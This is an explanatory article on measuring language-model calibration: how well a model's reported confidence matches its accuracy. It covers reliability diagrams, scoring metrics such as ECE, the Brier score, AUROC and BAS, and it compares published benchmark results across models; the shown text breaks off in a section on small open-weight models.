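# Does a language model's reported confidence reflect its accuracy? Measuring and comparing calibration across models

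## What does it mean for a model's reported confidence to match its accuracy?

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, which are programs trained to predict text. A model can answer a question and, if asked, report its confidence, the probability that its answer is correct, as a number ("90%") or in words ("highly likely"). Its accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, and calibration is how closely its reported confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration matters because models often write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording of an answer does little to help readers decide whether to trust it.

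Suppose someone asks three models whether the Sahara is the largest desert in the world. All three answer no, which is right because Antarctica is larger and counts as a desert. The first model reports 99% confidence, the second 85% and the third 60%. These numbers alone don't show which model is best informed. The third may know just as much about deserts but report lower confidence for everything, or the first may report 99% for nearly every answer, including wrong ones. To interpret the numbers, the reader needs each model's record, such as the share of the second model's answers at 85% confidence that were right.

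### A property of many answers

Later work on language models took its formal definition of calibration from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let p stand for any level of confidence between 0 and 1. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p,

P(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p

where the vertical bar reads "given that". If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, wrote down the same condition for a language model's answers to questions.

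A single answer usually can't show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because even a calibrated model that reports 60% should be wrong four times in ten. *Calibration of probabilities*, a review of research up to 1980 by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (published online in 2013), describes the subjectivist view that a probability is a degree of belief, with no "correct" value out in the world. Certainty is the exception, since one wrong answer at 100% rules out perfect calibration. At other confidence levels, a calibrated model's accuracy can differ widely from its reported confidence over a small number of answers. If it gives 20 answers at 80%, it will get 16 right on average, but 13 or 19 would be unremarkable.

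Calibration is also specific to the set of questions a model is asked. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to report its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, where its median accuracy across problem types was 21%. They then tested it on other arithmetic questions, each with several acceptable answers, where its median accuracy was 65%. Its reported confidence was too low on these questions, although it had matched accuracy much better on the kind of problem used in training.

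### Overconfidence, underconfidence and discrimination

A model is overconfident on a set of questions if its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same set of questions with answers already attached, about half of the answers deliberately false. They told each model that the answers were its own and asked for the probability that each was correct. Accuracy here is the share of supplied answers that were correct, which was 52% for every model. Because all the models judged the same answers, differences in their confidence can't reflect differences in answer quality. Mean confidence ranged from 54% for OpenAI's o3 to 96% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or about 2 to 44 points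 above accuracy.

The same model can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Michael and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o reported 86% confidence on average and got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it reported 79% confidence on average and got 93% right.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, gave the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% every time. It is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. For example, a model might report 90%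 for each of its 50 right answers and 80% for each of its 50 wrong ones. Its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but the 80% figure is badly misleading because none of those answers is right. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, noted that the AUROC does not measure calibration.

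A less accurate respondent can be better calibrated than a more accurate one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 200 questions to 15 models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right, and the most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7%. But the volunteer's confidence differed from their accuracy by about 5 points on average, compared with about 9 for the model. One volunteer is enough to show that this can happen, but is weak evidence about people in general.

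### How to read a reliability diagram

Researchers usually first check calibration by eye on a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Few answers have exactly the same reported confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidence and calculate each group's accuracy. The invented counts below are for a model that has answered 200 questions.

| Confidence group | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
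|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| 20–40% | 20 | 30% | 8 | 40% |
| 40–60% | 30 | 50% | 15 | 50% |
| 60–80% | 40 | 70% | 24 | 60% |
| 80–100% | 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% |

Each row becomes one point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model would have all its points on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Here, the two groups with the highest confidence lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident in those groups. The middle group lies on the diagonal, and the two groups with the lowest confidence lie above it, so the model is underconfident in those.

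Overall, the model got 129 of 200 answers right, or 64.5%, with a mean confidence of 72.5%, so its overconfidence gap is 8 points. The gap is 15 points at the top of the confidence scale, but the underconfident groups lower the overall figure. In a more extreme case, the two kinds of error could cancel completely, giving a badly calibrated model a gap of zero.

The slope also matters. The invented points rise from left to right, so higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. In the diagrams by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 stays close to the diagonal, while the curve for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is nearly flat. Gemini's answers are therefore only slightly more likely to be correct when it reports high confidence than when it reports low confidence.

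The plot doesn't show how many answers are in each group, a limitation Guo and colleagues warned about. Half of the invented answers are in the last group, while the first has only ten, so one more right answer there would raise its accuracy by 10 percentage points. A histogram of the confidence values, like those Guo and colleagues printed for two of their networks, shows the group sizes. Kadavath and colleagues instead put the same number of predictions in every group, which makes the points more equally reliable but makes some groups span a much wider range of confidence than others.

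### Where the number comes from

Reported confidence is one of three sources of confidence scores in a classification that *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) takes from an earlier survey.

- Reported confidence comes from asking. The tester tells the model to state how likely its answer is to be right.
- Token confidence comes from inside the model. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one; the tester computes a score from those probabilities.
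- Sampling agreement comes from repetition. The tester puts the same question to the model several times and counts how many answers agree, so that seven matching answers out of ten make 70%.

These scores can differ for the same answer because, as Lin and colleagues observed, token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, whereas a person who says "probably" is unsure about the claim. For example, a model asked to name the first American president may divide nearly all its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", which are the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by offering lettered options, so that each possible answer was a single token.

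Tests of closed commercial models, which outsiders can use only through the company's interface, mostly rely on reported confidence, largely for practical reasons. Many companies don't release token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get none from o3 and no usable ones from the DeepSeek models, and for GPT-4o they saw only those of the five most likely tokens. They also point out that if a model has already written "the answer should be C" while reasoning, the probability of the token "C" at the end is poor evidence of whether C is right. Sampling agreement needs no inside access, but it multiplies the cost. Tian and colleagues used only ten samples per question to save money. Asking the model for a number takes one extra line in the prompt and works on any model that can write. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that the reply may partly reflect the wording of the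 request instead of the model's actual uncertainty.

### The same test for every model

In a multi-model evaluation, every model answers the same questions, is asked for its confidence in the same way, and has its answers graded by the same rule. If any of these differs between two models, a difference in their calibration may come from the test rather than the models.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each model the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times. The questions are private, so they can't have been in any model's training data. Every question ended with the same instructions, which asked for a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Some models refused certain questions, often on copyright grounds. The study counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because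 dropping refusals would have made the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better. Michael and colleagues instead left out replies they could not read or score, and kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable answer. Both rules treat all the models within a study the same way.

Grading also needs care when models answer in their own words. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer, because a literal comparison would have marked many correct answers wrong. A grader that is too strict lowers measured accuracy without changing confidence, so every model looks more overconfident than it is.

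Models can't always be tested with the same settings. Michael and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies between runs, to 0 for every model except o3, which accepts only a temperature of 1.

### From weather forecasts to language models

The study of calibration began with people. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a method in *Monthly Weather Review* for checking forecasts that state a probability, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues still rank models by the score named after him. The 1981 report version of *Calibration of Probabilities* found weather forecasters, who typically had years of practice with probabilities, "quite well calibrated". Most other people did worse. In typical laboratory results given by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people were right about 75% of the time when they reported 90% confidence, and wrong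 about 20% of the time when they reported complete certainty, though they were confident enough in those answers to bet money on them.

People's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on general-knowledge questions they got right less than about three quarters of the time, and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. One simple explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If accuracy falls from 90% on an easy test to 50% on a hard one, while mean confidence falls only from 80% to 70%, then 10 points of underconfidence become 20 points of overconfidence. Other researchers have attributed the effect to faulty reasoning, the experimenters' choice of questions, or statistical artefact. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in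 choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) derives the mathematical conditions for the effect and concludes that nearly all types of judges show it. If so, finding the effect in a new judge reveals little about how that judge thinks. GPT-4o's results on the law school and SAT questions show the same pattern.

A 2005 study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way classification. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an older design with a modern one of 110 layers. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy. They linked the problem to larger networks and weaker safeguards against overfitting, but did not claim to have shown the cause. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested three language models of that time on question answering and concluded fairly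 emphatically that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated.

Calibration results for language models improved in 2022. Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found the large ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but they measured token confidence, not reported confidence. The same year, Lin and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could learn to report calibrated confidence itself. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to report their confidence without training them to do so. Reported confidence was usually better calibrated than sampling agreement. On trivia questions, GPT-4's reported confidence differed from its accuracy by about 2 points on average, compared with about 8 for sampling agreement. Claude 1 was weaker at reporting its confidence, and on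 science exam questions its reported confidence was further from its accuracy than its sampling agreement was.

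## How is calibration scored?

A reliability diagram shows where a model's confidence and accuracy differ. Comparing many diagrams by eye is hard, so researchers reduce each one to a few numbers. These numbers measure different things. In a hypothetical example, three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right.

- Model A reports 95% confidence every time.
- Model B reports 70% every time.
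- Model C reports 90% on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It reports 40% on the other 40 and gets 16 right.

Model A is overconfident. Models B and C are both calibrated because their accuracy matches their reported confidence. B is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, while C is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% and 40% of the time when it reports 40%. But only C's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check, because it varies from answer to answer.

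### Distance between confidence and accuracy

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. It is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 for model A and 0 for model B. Model C's mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70, so its gap is also 0. The tester can calculate the gap without grouping the answers, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, as in the earlier reliability table.

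Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this problem by ignoring the sign. The tester groups the answers as for a reliability diagram and averages the distances between accuracy and mean confidence, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here n is the total number of answers, and group k has nₖ answers, accuracy aₖ and mean confidence cₖ. All of model A's answers are in one group, 25 points from the diagonal, so its ECE is 0.25. Models B and C have an ECE of 0. The 200 invented answers in the earlier reliability table have an ECE of 0.11. Their overconfidence gap is only 0.08, because the underconfident groups reduce that gap but add to ECE.

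ECE is easy to interpret as an average number of percentage points. But any model could get an ECE close to 0 by reporting its overall accuracy for every answer, as model B does.

RMS calibration error squares the distances before averaging them, then takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ / n) × (aₖ − cₖ)² )

RMS calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large errors more weight. Suppose one model is 10 points too confident on every answer, while another is 50 points too confident on a fifth of its answers and calibrated on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but the RMS calibration error is 0.10 for the first and 0.22 for the second. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, preferred the squared form because extremely poorly calibrated predictions tend to do more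 harm in practice. But the result is no longer a plain average of percentage points, and like ECE, it depends on how the tester groups the answers.

### Why ECE depends on the grouping

Suppose a model reports 62% confidence on 50 questions and gets 40 right, then reports 78% on another 50 and gets 30 right. With groups 10 points wide, the two sets of answers fall in separate groups. Confidence and accuracy differ by 18 points in each, so ECE is 0.18. With groups 20 points wide, the same answers all fall between 60% and 80%. Mean confidence and accuracy in that group are both 70%, so ECE is 0.

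Narrower groups reduce this kind of cancellation, but each contains fewer answers, so its accuracy depends more on chance. Model B's ECE is exactly 0 only because it got exactly 70 questions right. If it had a 70% chance of being right on each of another 100 questions, its accuracy would typically differ from 70% by about 4 points, and ECE would count that difference as miscalibration. Splitting the answers into more groups would make this problem worse, because chance differences in separate groups can't cancel.

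Roelofs and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times and scoring it with 15 groups of equal width. The true calibration error was zero, but the measured ECE was consistently large. They found that the upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that the best number of groups rises with the number of answers. With unlimited data, the bias is downward because grouping can only hide miscalibration.

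These choices can change which model looks better. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) examined how rankings change with the number of groups and recommended putting an equal number of answers in each group to make rankings more stable. Roelofs and colleagues also found that equal-sized groups gave less biased results than equal-width ones. They proposed using the largest number of equal-sized groups for which accuracy still rises from each group to the next. For ten image classifiers, they compared three recalibration methods, which convert a model's confidence into the accuracy observed at that level on earlier answers. The best method according to standard ECE matched the best according to a more careful estimate for three of the ten classifiers, compared with seven for their version of ECE.

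Advice on grouping confidence values for image classifiers doesn't fully apply to reported confidence, which takes far fewer distinct values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions. A tester can't divide such reports into groups with equal numbers of reports without arbitrarily splitting identical values. If the tester uses equal-width groups instead, most are empty or nearly empty. Round values such as 90% also fall on the boundary between two of the usual ten equal-width groups, so the tester has to decide where to put them.

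According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared form of calibration error from a finite sample without some assumptions. If every answer has a slightly different confidence, a tester has only one answer at each level from which to estimate accuracy. The problem is milder when a model reports only a few round numbers, because the tester can collect many answers at 95%, for example, and count how many are right.

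### What smoothing changes

Even with unlimited data, ECE can jump after a tiny change in confidence. Suppose model B reports 70.1% for its 70 right answers and 69.9% for its 30 wrong ones, instead of 70% for all of them. If each value has its own group, accuracy is 100% at 70.1% and 0% at 69.9%. ECE rises from 0 to about 0.42, although each report moved by only 0.1 percentage points. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a model arbitrarily close to perfect calibration can have an ECE of almost 0.5.

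*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) avoids these jumps by replacing groups with weighted averages. At each confidence level, it averages the difference between outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and confidence over all the answers, giving the most weight to answers with confidence close to that level. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the confidence scale, so levels with many answers count for more. In the example above, the answers at 69.9% and 70.1% get almost the same weight at every level, so the smoothed score stays close to 0.

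The smoothed score depends on the width of the weighting curve instead of the width of the groups. Too much smoothing hides real errors, while too little brings back the jumps. Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets the width automatically, in proportion to the calibration error it finds. For one set of predictions, ordinary ECE with 15 groups was 0.161, while the smoothed score was 0.138, with a margin of 0.016. Some researchers still set the width themselves, such as the fixed value of 0.05 that *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) used for its smoothed reliability diagrams of language models.

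Smoothing also has drawbacks. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, point out that the smoothed score is a different quantity from the average distance that ECE is meant to estimate. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that smoothed diagrams don't show sharpness, which reflects how informative the confidence is. Sharpness distinguishes model C from model B.

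### Scores based on the order of the answers

AUROC measures discrimination. To calculate it, the tester compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Models A and B each give all their answers the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5. Model C has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,296 of them, and the two are tied in 708. Its AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79.

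AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If model C reported 99% instead of 90%, and 98% instead of 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.79, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.29. AUROC is therefore a suitable measure when confidence is used to decide which answers to check first.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is a related measure for users who accept only the answers with the highest confidence. Coverage is the share of answers they accept, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The tester ranks the n answers from most to least confident and averages the risk over every possible cutoff:

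AURC = (1 / n) × Σ (errors among the k most confident answers / k), for k from 1 to n

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among the answers a user accepts, averaged over all confidence cutoffs, so lower is better. Model C's error rate is 10% if users accept only its 60 most confident answers and 30% if they accept everything. Its AURC is about 0.15, with tied answers in random order. For models A and B, confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to accept, so the expected error rate is 30% at every cutoff and AURC is 0.30.

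Like AUROC, AURC depends only on the order of the answers. It also combines discrimination and accuracy in one number. A model that gets 90 of the 100 questions right and reports the same confidence every time would have an AURC of 0.10, better than model C's, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

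Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Each of model A's right answers contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong answer contributes 0.95² = 0.9025, so its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. Model B's score is 0.21 and model C's is 0.15. The calculation uses each answer separately, which avoids the grouping problem.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Suppose a model believes that its answer has probability p of being right, but reports q. If the belief is correct, the squared difference will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

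p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the model reports its true belief. If that belief is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, the same as model B's score, and reporting 95% gives 0.2725, the same as model A's.

Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome keeps a model from improving its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If the score were the plain distance, a model that assigned its answer a 70% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but 0.30, which is lower and therefore better, for reporting 100%. It would do best by reporting 100% for every answer to which it assigned more than a 50% chance of being right.

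Log loss is another strictly proper rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a wrong answer at confidence s receives a penalty of −ln(1 − s). This penalty grows without limit as s approaches 100%, whereas a wrong answer adds at most 1 to the sum that is averaged to give the Brier score.

Under a proper scoring rule, a model can't improve its expected score, calculated from its own beliefs, by reporting a number that differs from them. This doesn't guarantee that a language model reports its beliefs, because it may never have been trained on the score and may not hold its beliefs as exact probabilities.

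### What makes up a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. If all the answers in each group have the same confidence, the algebra above applies to each group, and its mean squared difference is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

Brier score = Σ (nₖ / n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

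where a is the overall accuracy. The first part is calibration error, which is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second is resolution, which is larger when the accuracy of the groups differs more from the overall accuracy. The formula subtracts it because it is useful to separate answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. The last part is the difficulty term, which depends only on the share of answers that are right and is largest when that share is 50%.

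The table gives all the scores for the three models.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error (Murphy) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Difficulty term | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.2725 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

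Model A scores worse than B only because of its calibration error, and C scores better than B only because of its resolution. C's accuracy is 20 points above the overall 70% in its group at 90% and 30 points below it in its group at 40%, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

The calibration part is also the amount by which the score would fall if someone replaced each reported confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Replacing model A's 95% with 70% would lower its Brier score by 0.0625, while doing the same for models B and C would not change their scores. Berta and colleagues use this definition to estimate the calibration part without groups. They learn the replacement values from some of the answers and test them on the rest, so that fitting chance patterns doesn't inflate the estimate. On average, their estimate is no higher than the true calibration error.

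Because the Brier score combines three quantities, a low score doesn't by itself show good calibration. Suppose another model reports 80% for each of its 70 right answers and 20% for each of its 30 wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.04, much better than model C's, although its confidence differs from its accuracy by 20 points in both groups. A calibrated model can also have a poor Brier score because its confidence doesn't vary, as with model B.

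The same problem affects real comparisons. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the models with the lowest Brier scores as the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the human volunteer 0.105, but the model's ECE was almost twice the volunteer's. The model's slightly better Brier score must therefore have come from something other than calibration, such as its higher accuracy.

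Brier scores also need a baseline. A guesser who picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench scored worse. But the same guesser would also score better than model B, which is right 70% of the time. The difficulty term is smaller at 25% accuracy than at 70%. This is one reason why Brier scores, like ECE, are hard to compare between models of different accuracy, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*.

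### A score based on decisions

ECE averages over groups of answers, so a few very confident errors may have little effect on it, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) developed the Behavioral Alignment Score to give these errors more weight. The score is based on what would happen if someone used the model's confidence to decide whether to give its answer or abstain.

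The score depends on a threshold t between 0 and 1 that represents how cautious the user is. A right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) on average, which is zero or more exactly when p is at least t. The user doesn't know p, so the rule is to give the answer if the reported confidence s is at least t.

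Wu and colleagues then average over all thresholds, treating every level of caution as equally common. The user gives the answer at every threshold up to s, so each answer contributes

- s if it is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer contributes −0.50 at 70% confidence, −2.05 at 95% and −3.62 at 99%. The expected contribution is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p, so honest reporting gives the best expected score here too. BAS is the average contribution, so higher is better, and its upper limit is 1. Models A, B and C score 0.05, 0.34 and 0.44.

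If model A reported 99.99% instead of 95%, its ECE would rise only from 0.25 to 0.30, but its BAS would fall from 0.05 to −1.76.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam) and AIME (an American mathematics competition). Each model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. On MedQA, every model had a positive BAS, from 0.39 to 0.76, and ECE ranged from about 3 to 14 points. On SimpleQA, ECE ranged from 49 to 84 points and every model had a negative BAS, so a user who relied on a model's confidence to decide when to use its answers would have done better by never using them.

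The clearest case for the new score comes from comparing two models on SimpleQA. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model score almost the same on the older measures.

| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| ECE | 68.1 points | 68.8 points |
| AURC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BAS | −2.97 | −1.26 |

Both models reported high confidence in many wrong answers, but Llama 3.3 reported confidence close to 100% in more of them. The two models also had similar ECE on AIME (52.8 and 54.8 points), with BAS of −3.81 and −1.42. That comparison is less informative because Mistral Medium got 30% of the problems right and Llama 3.3 got 8%. But higher accuracy didn't always mean a better BAS. GPT-4o got more AIME problems right than Mistral's small model (11.7% compared with 5%) but had a worse BAS (−5.06 compared with −1.68).

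The size of these differences depends partly on where confidence is capped. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single wrong answer at 100% would make the average meaningless. Wu and colleagues therefore cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss on one answer to about 8.2 points. A cap of 99% would limit it to about 3.6. The score can thus depend heavily on whether a model tends to report 95% or 100% for its most confident answers, and Dai and Wang's results suggest that this tendency differs between models.

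BAS also treats overconfidence and underconfidence differently, unlike the Brier score and log loss. Suppose a model gets one question right and one wrong. Its Brier score is about 0.50 and its log loss about 3.45 whether it reports 99.9% confidence both times or 0.1% both times. Its BAS is −2.45 at 99.9% and just above 0 at 0.1%, because a model that reports 0.1% confidence almost always abstains. In the tests, though, BAS and log loss were highly correlated, since the models were overconfident much more often than underconfident. Log loss may therefore rank current models nearly as well, although its values can't be interpreted directly in terms of answering and abstaining.

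Changing how the models reported confidence improved their BAS considerably. Asking Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with probabilities raised its score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibration on 1,000 separate questions raised it to 0.02 and reduced ECE from 68.1 points to 1.5. But a model with Llama's 19.4% accuracy would also get a BAS of 0.02 by reporting 19.4% for every answer. Recalibration removed nearly all of the overconfidence, but the resulting confidence scores were hardly more useful than the model's overall accuracy.

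## Is a model that reports high confidence on every question poorly calibrated?

It depends on how often the model is right on those questions. A model that reports 95% every time is calibrated on a test where it gets 95% of answers right, and badly overconfident on one where it gets 40% right. On either test, its confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same number. Models A and B in the previous section were both of this kind.

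### Scores for constant confidence

Suppose a model reports the same confidence q for every answer and has accuracy a. All its answers fall into one group, so the ECE formula has a single term:

ECE = |a − q|

For the Brier score, a share a of the answers are right and contribute (1 − q)² each, while the remaining 1 − a are wrong and contribute q² each:

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

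Yang and colleagues use these formulas to show how accuracy affects both scores when confidence stays the same. If q is above 50%, 1 − 2q is negative, so the Brier score improves as accuracy rises. ECE also improves as long as accuracy is below q. For a model that always reports 100%, both formulas reduce to 1 − a, the model's error rate.

The table applies the formulas to a model that always reports 95%.

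| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.5425 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model reports the same confidence on both tests, but it would look perfectly calibrated on the easy test alone and extremely overconfident on the hard test alone. A model with constant confidence can be calibrated on two tests only if its accuracy is the same on both, so a tester needs questions of varying difficulty to find the problem. Some real models come close to this pattern. In a test by Michael and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely fell as questions got harder.

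A tester who mixes easy and hard questions in one test still has to score each level of difficulty separately, because a single score can hide miscalibration. With equal numbers of questions from the two tests above, overall accuracy would be 67.5%. A model with the same accuracy on each half that reported 67.5% confidence for every answer would have an ECE of 0 on the mixture, although it would be 27.5 points underconfident on the easy half and 27.5 points overconfident on the hard half.

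The Brier score only partly avoids rewarding constant confidence. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is usually above zero. At 95% accuracy, however, that Brier score is only 0.0475, so on an easy test such a model can get an excellent Brier score as well as a perfect ECE. Its AUROC is always 0.5, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the other two metrics.

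Recalibration can't make constant confidence informative. On the hard test, it would replace 95% with 40%, so a user who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence would go from accepting everything to accepting nothing.

Constant confidence can be the best a model can do. A model predicting fair coin flips should report 50% every time, because nothing distinguishes one flip from another. On ordinary questions, a model knows some answers much better than others, and if it reports constant confidence, users can't use that confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

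### Flat confidence in a small test on birds

A small benchmark from July 2026 includes a real case of flat confidence getting the best ECE. DanRKAlex (2026), in *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, used 54 items to ask six OpenAI and Anthropic models how many species are in particular genera, families and orders of birds. For each item, the model gave low, middle and high estimates, meant as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of what it thought the number could be. Some of the groups were stable, while taxonomists were still revising others, so a good forecaster should have been surer of some answers than others.

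GPT-4o had the best expected calibration error (ECE) of the six models because its confidence and accuracy were both flat and happened to match. DanRKAlex calls this a misranking, and the other results support that view. GPT-4o sometimes treated a genus and a family as the same size, a mistake that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't make. Opus 4.8 had the best continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for numerical estimates.

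A model can also vary its confidence without being well calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 in this test, but was worse calibrated.

The benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably, and its author, DanRKAlex, calls it underpowered. With 54 answers, chance would typically move a model's accuracy by 6 or 7 points unless that accuracy was close to 0% or 100%, so GPT-4o's first place could disappear in a larger test. DanRKAlex estimated that separating Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.8 would take a sample of about 1,000, and separating Sonnet 5 from Opus 4.8 more than 3,000. In a companion post, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, the author also wondered whether the models understood the request for percentiles.

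### Small models that are nearly always certain

The clearest examples of almost constant confidence come from small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and then gave its confidence as a percentage.

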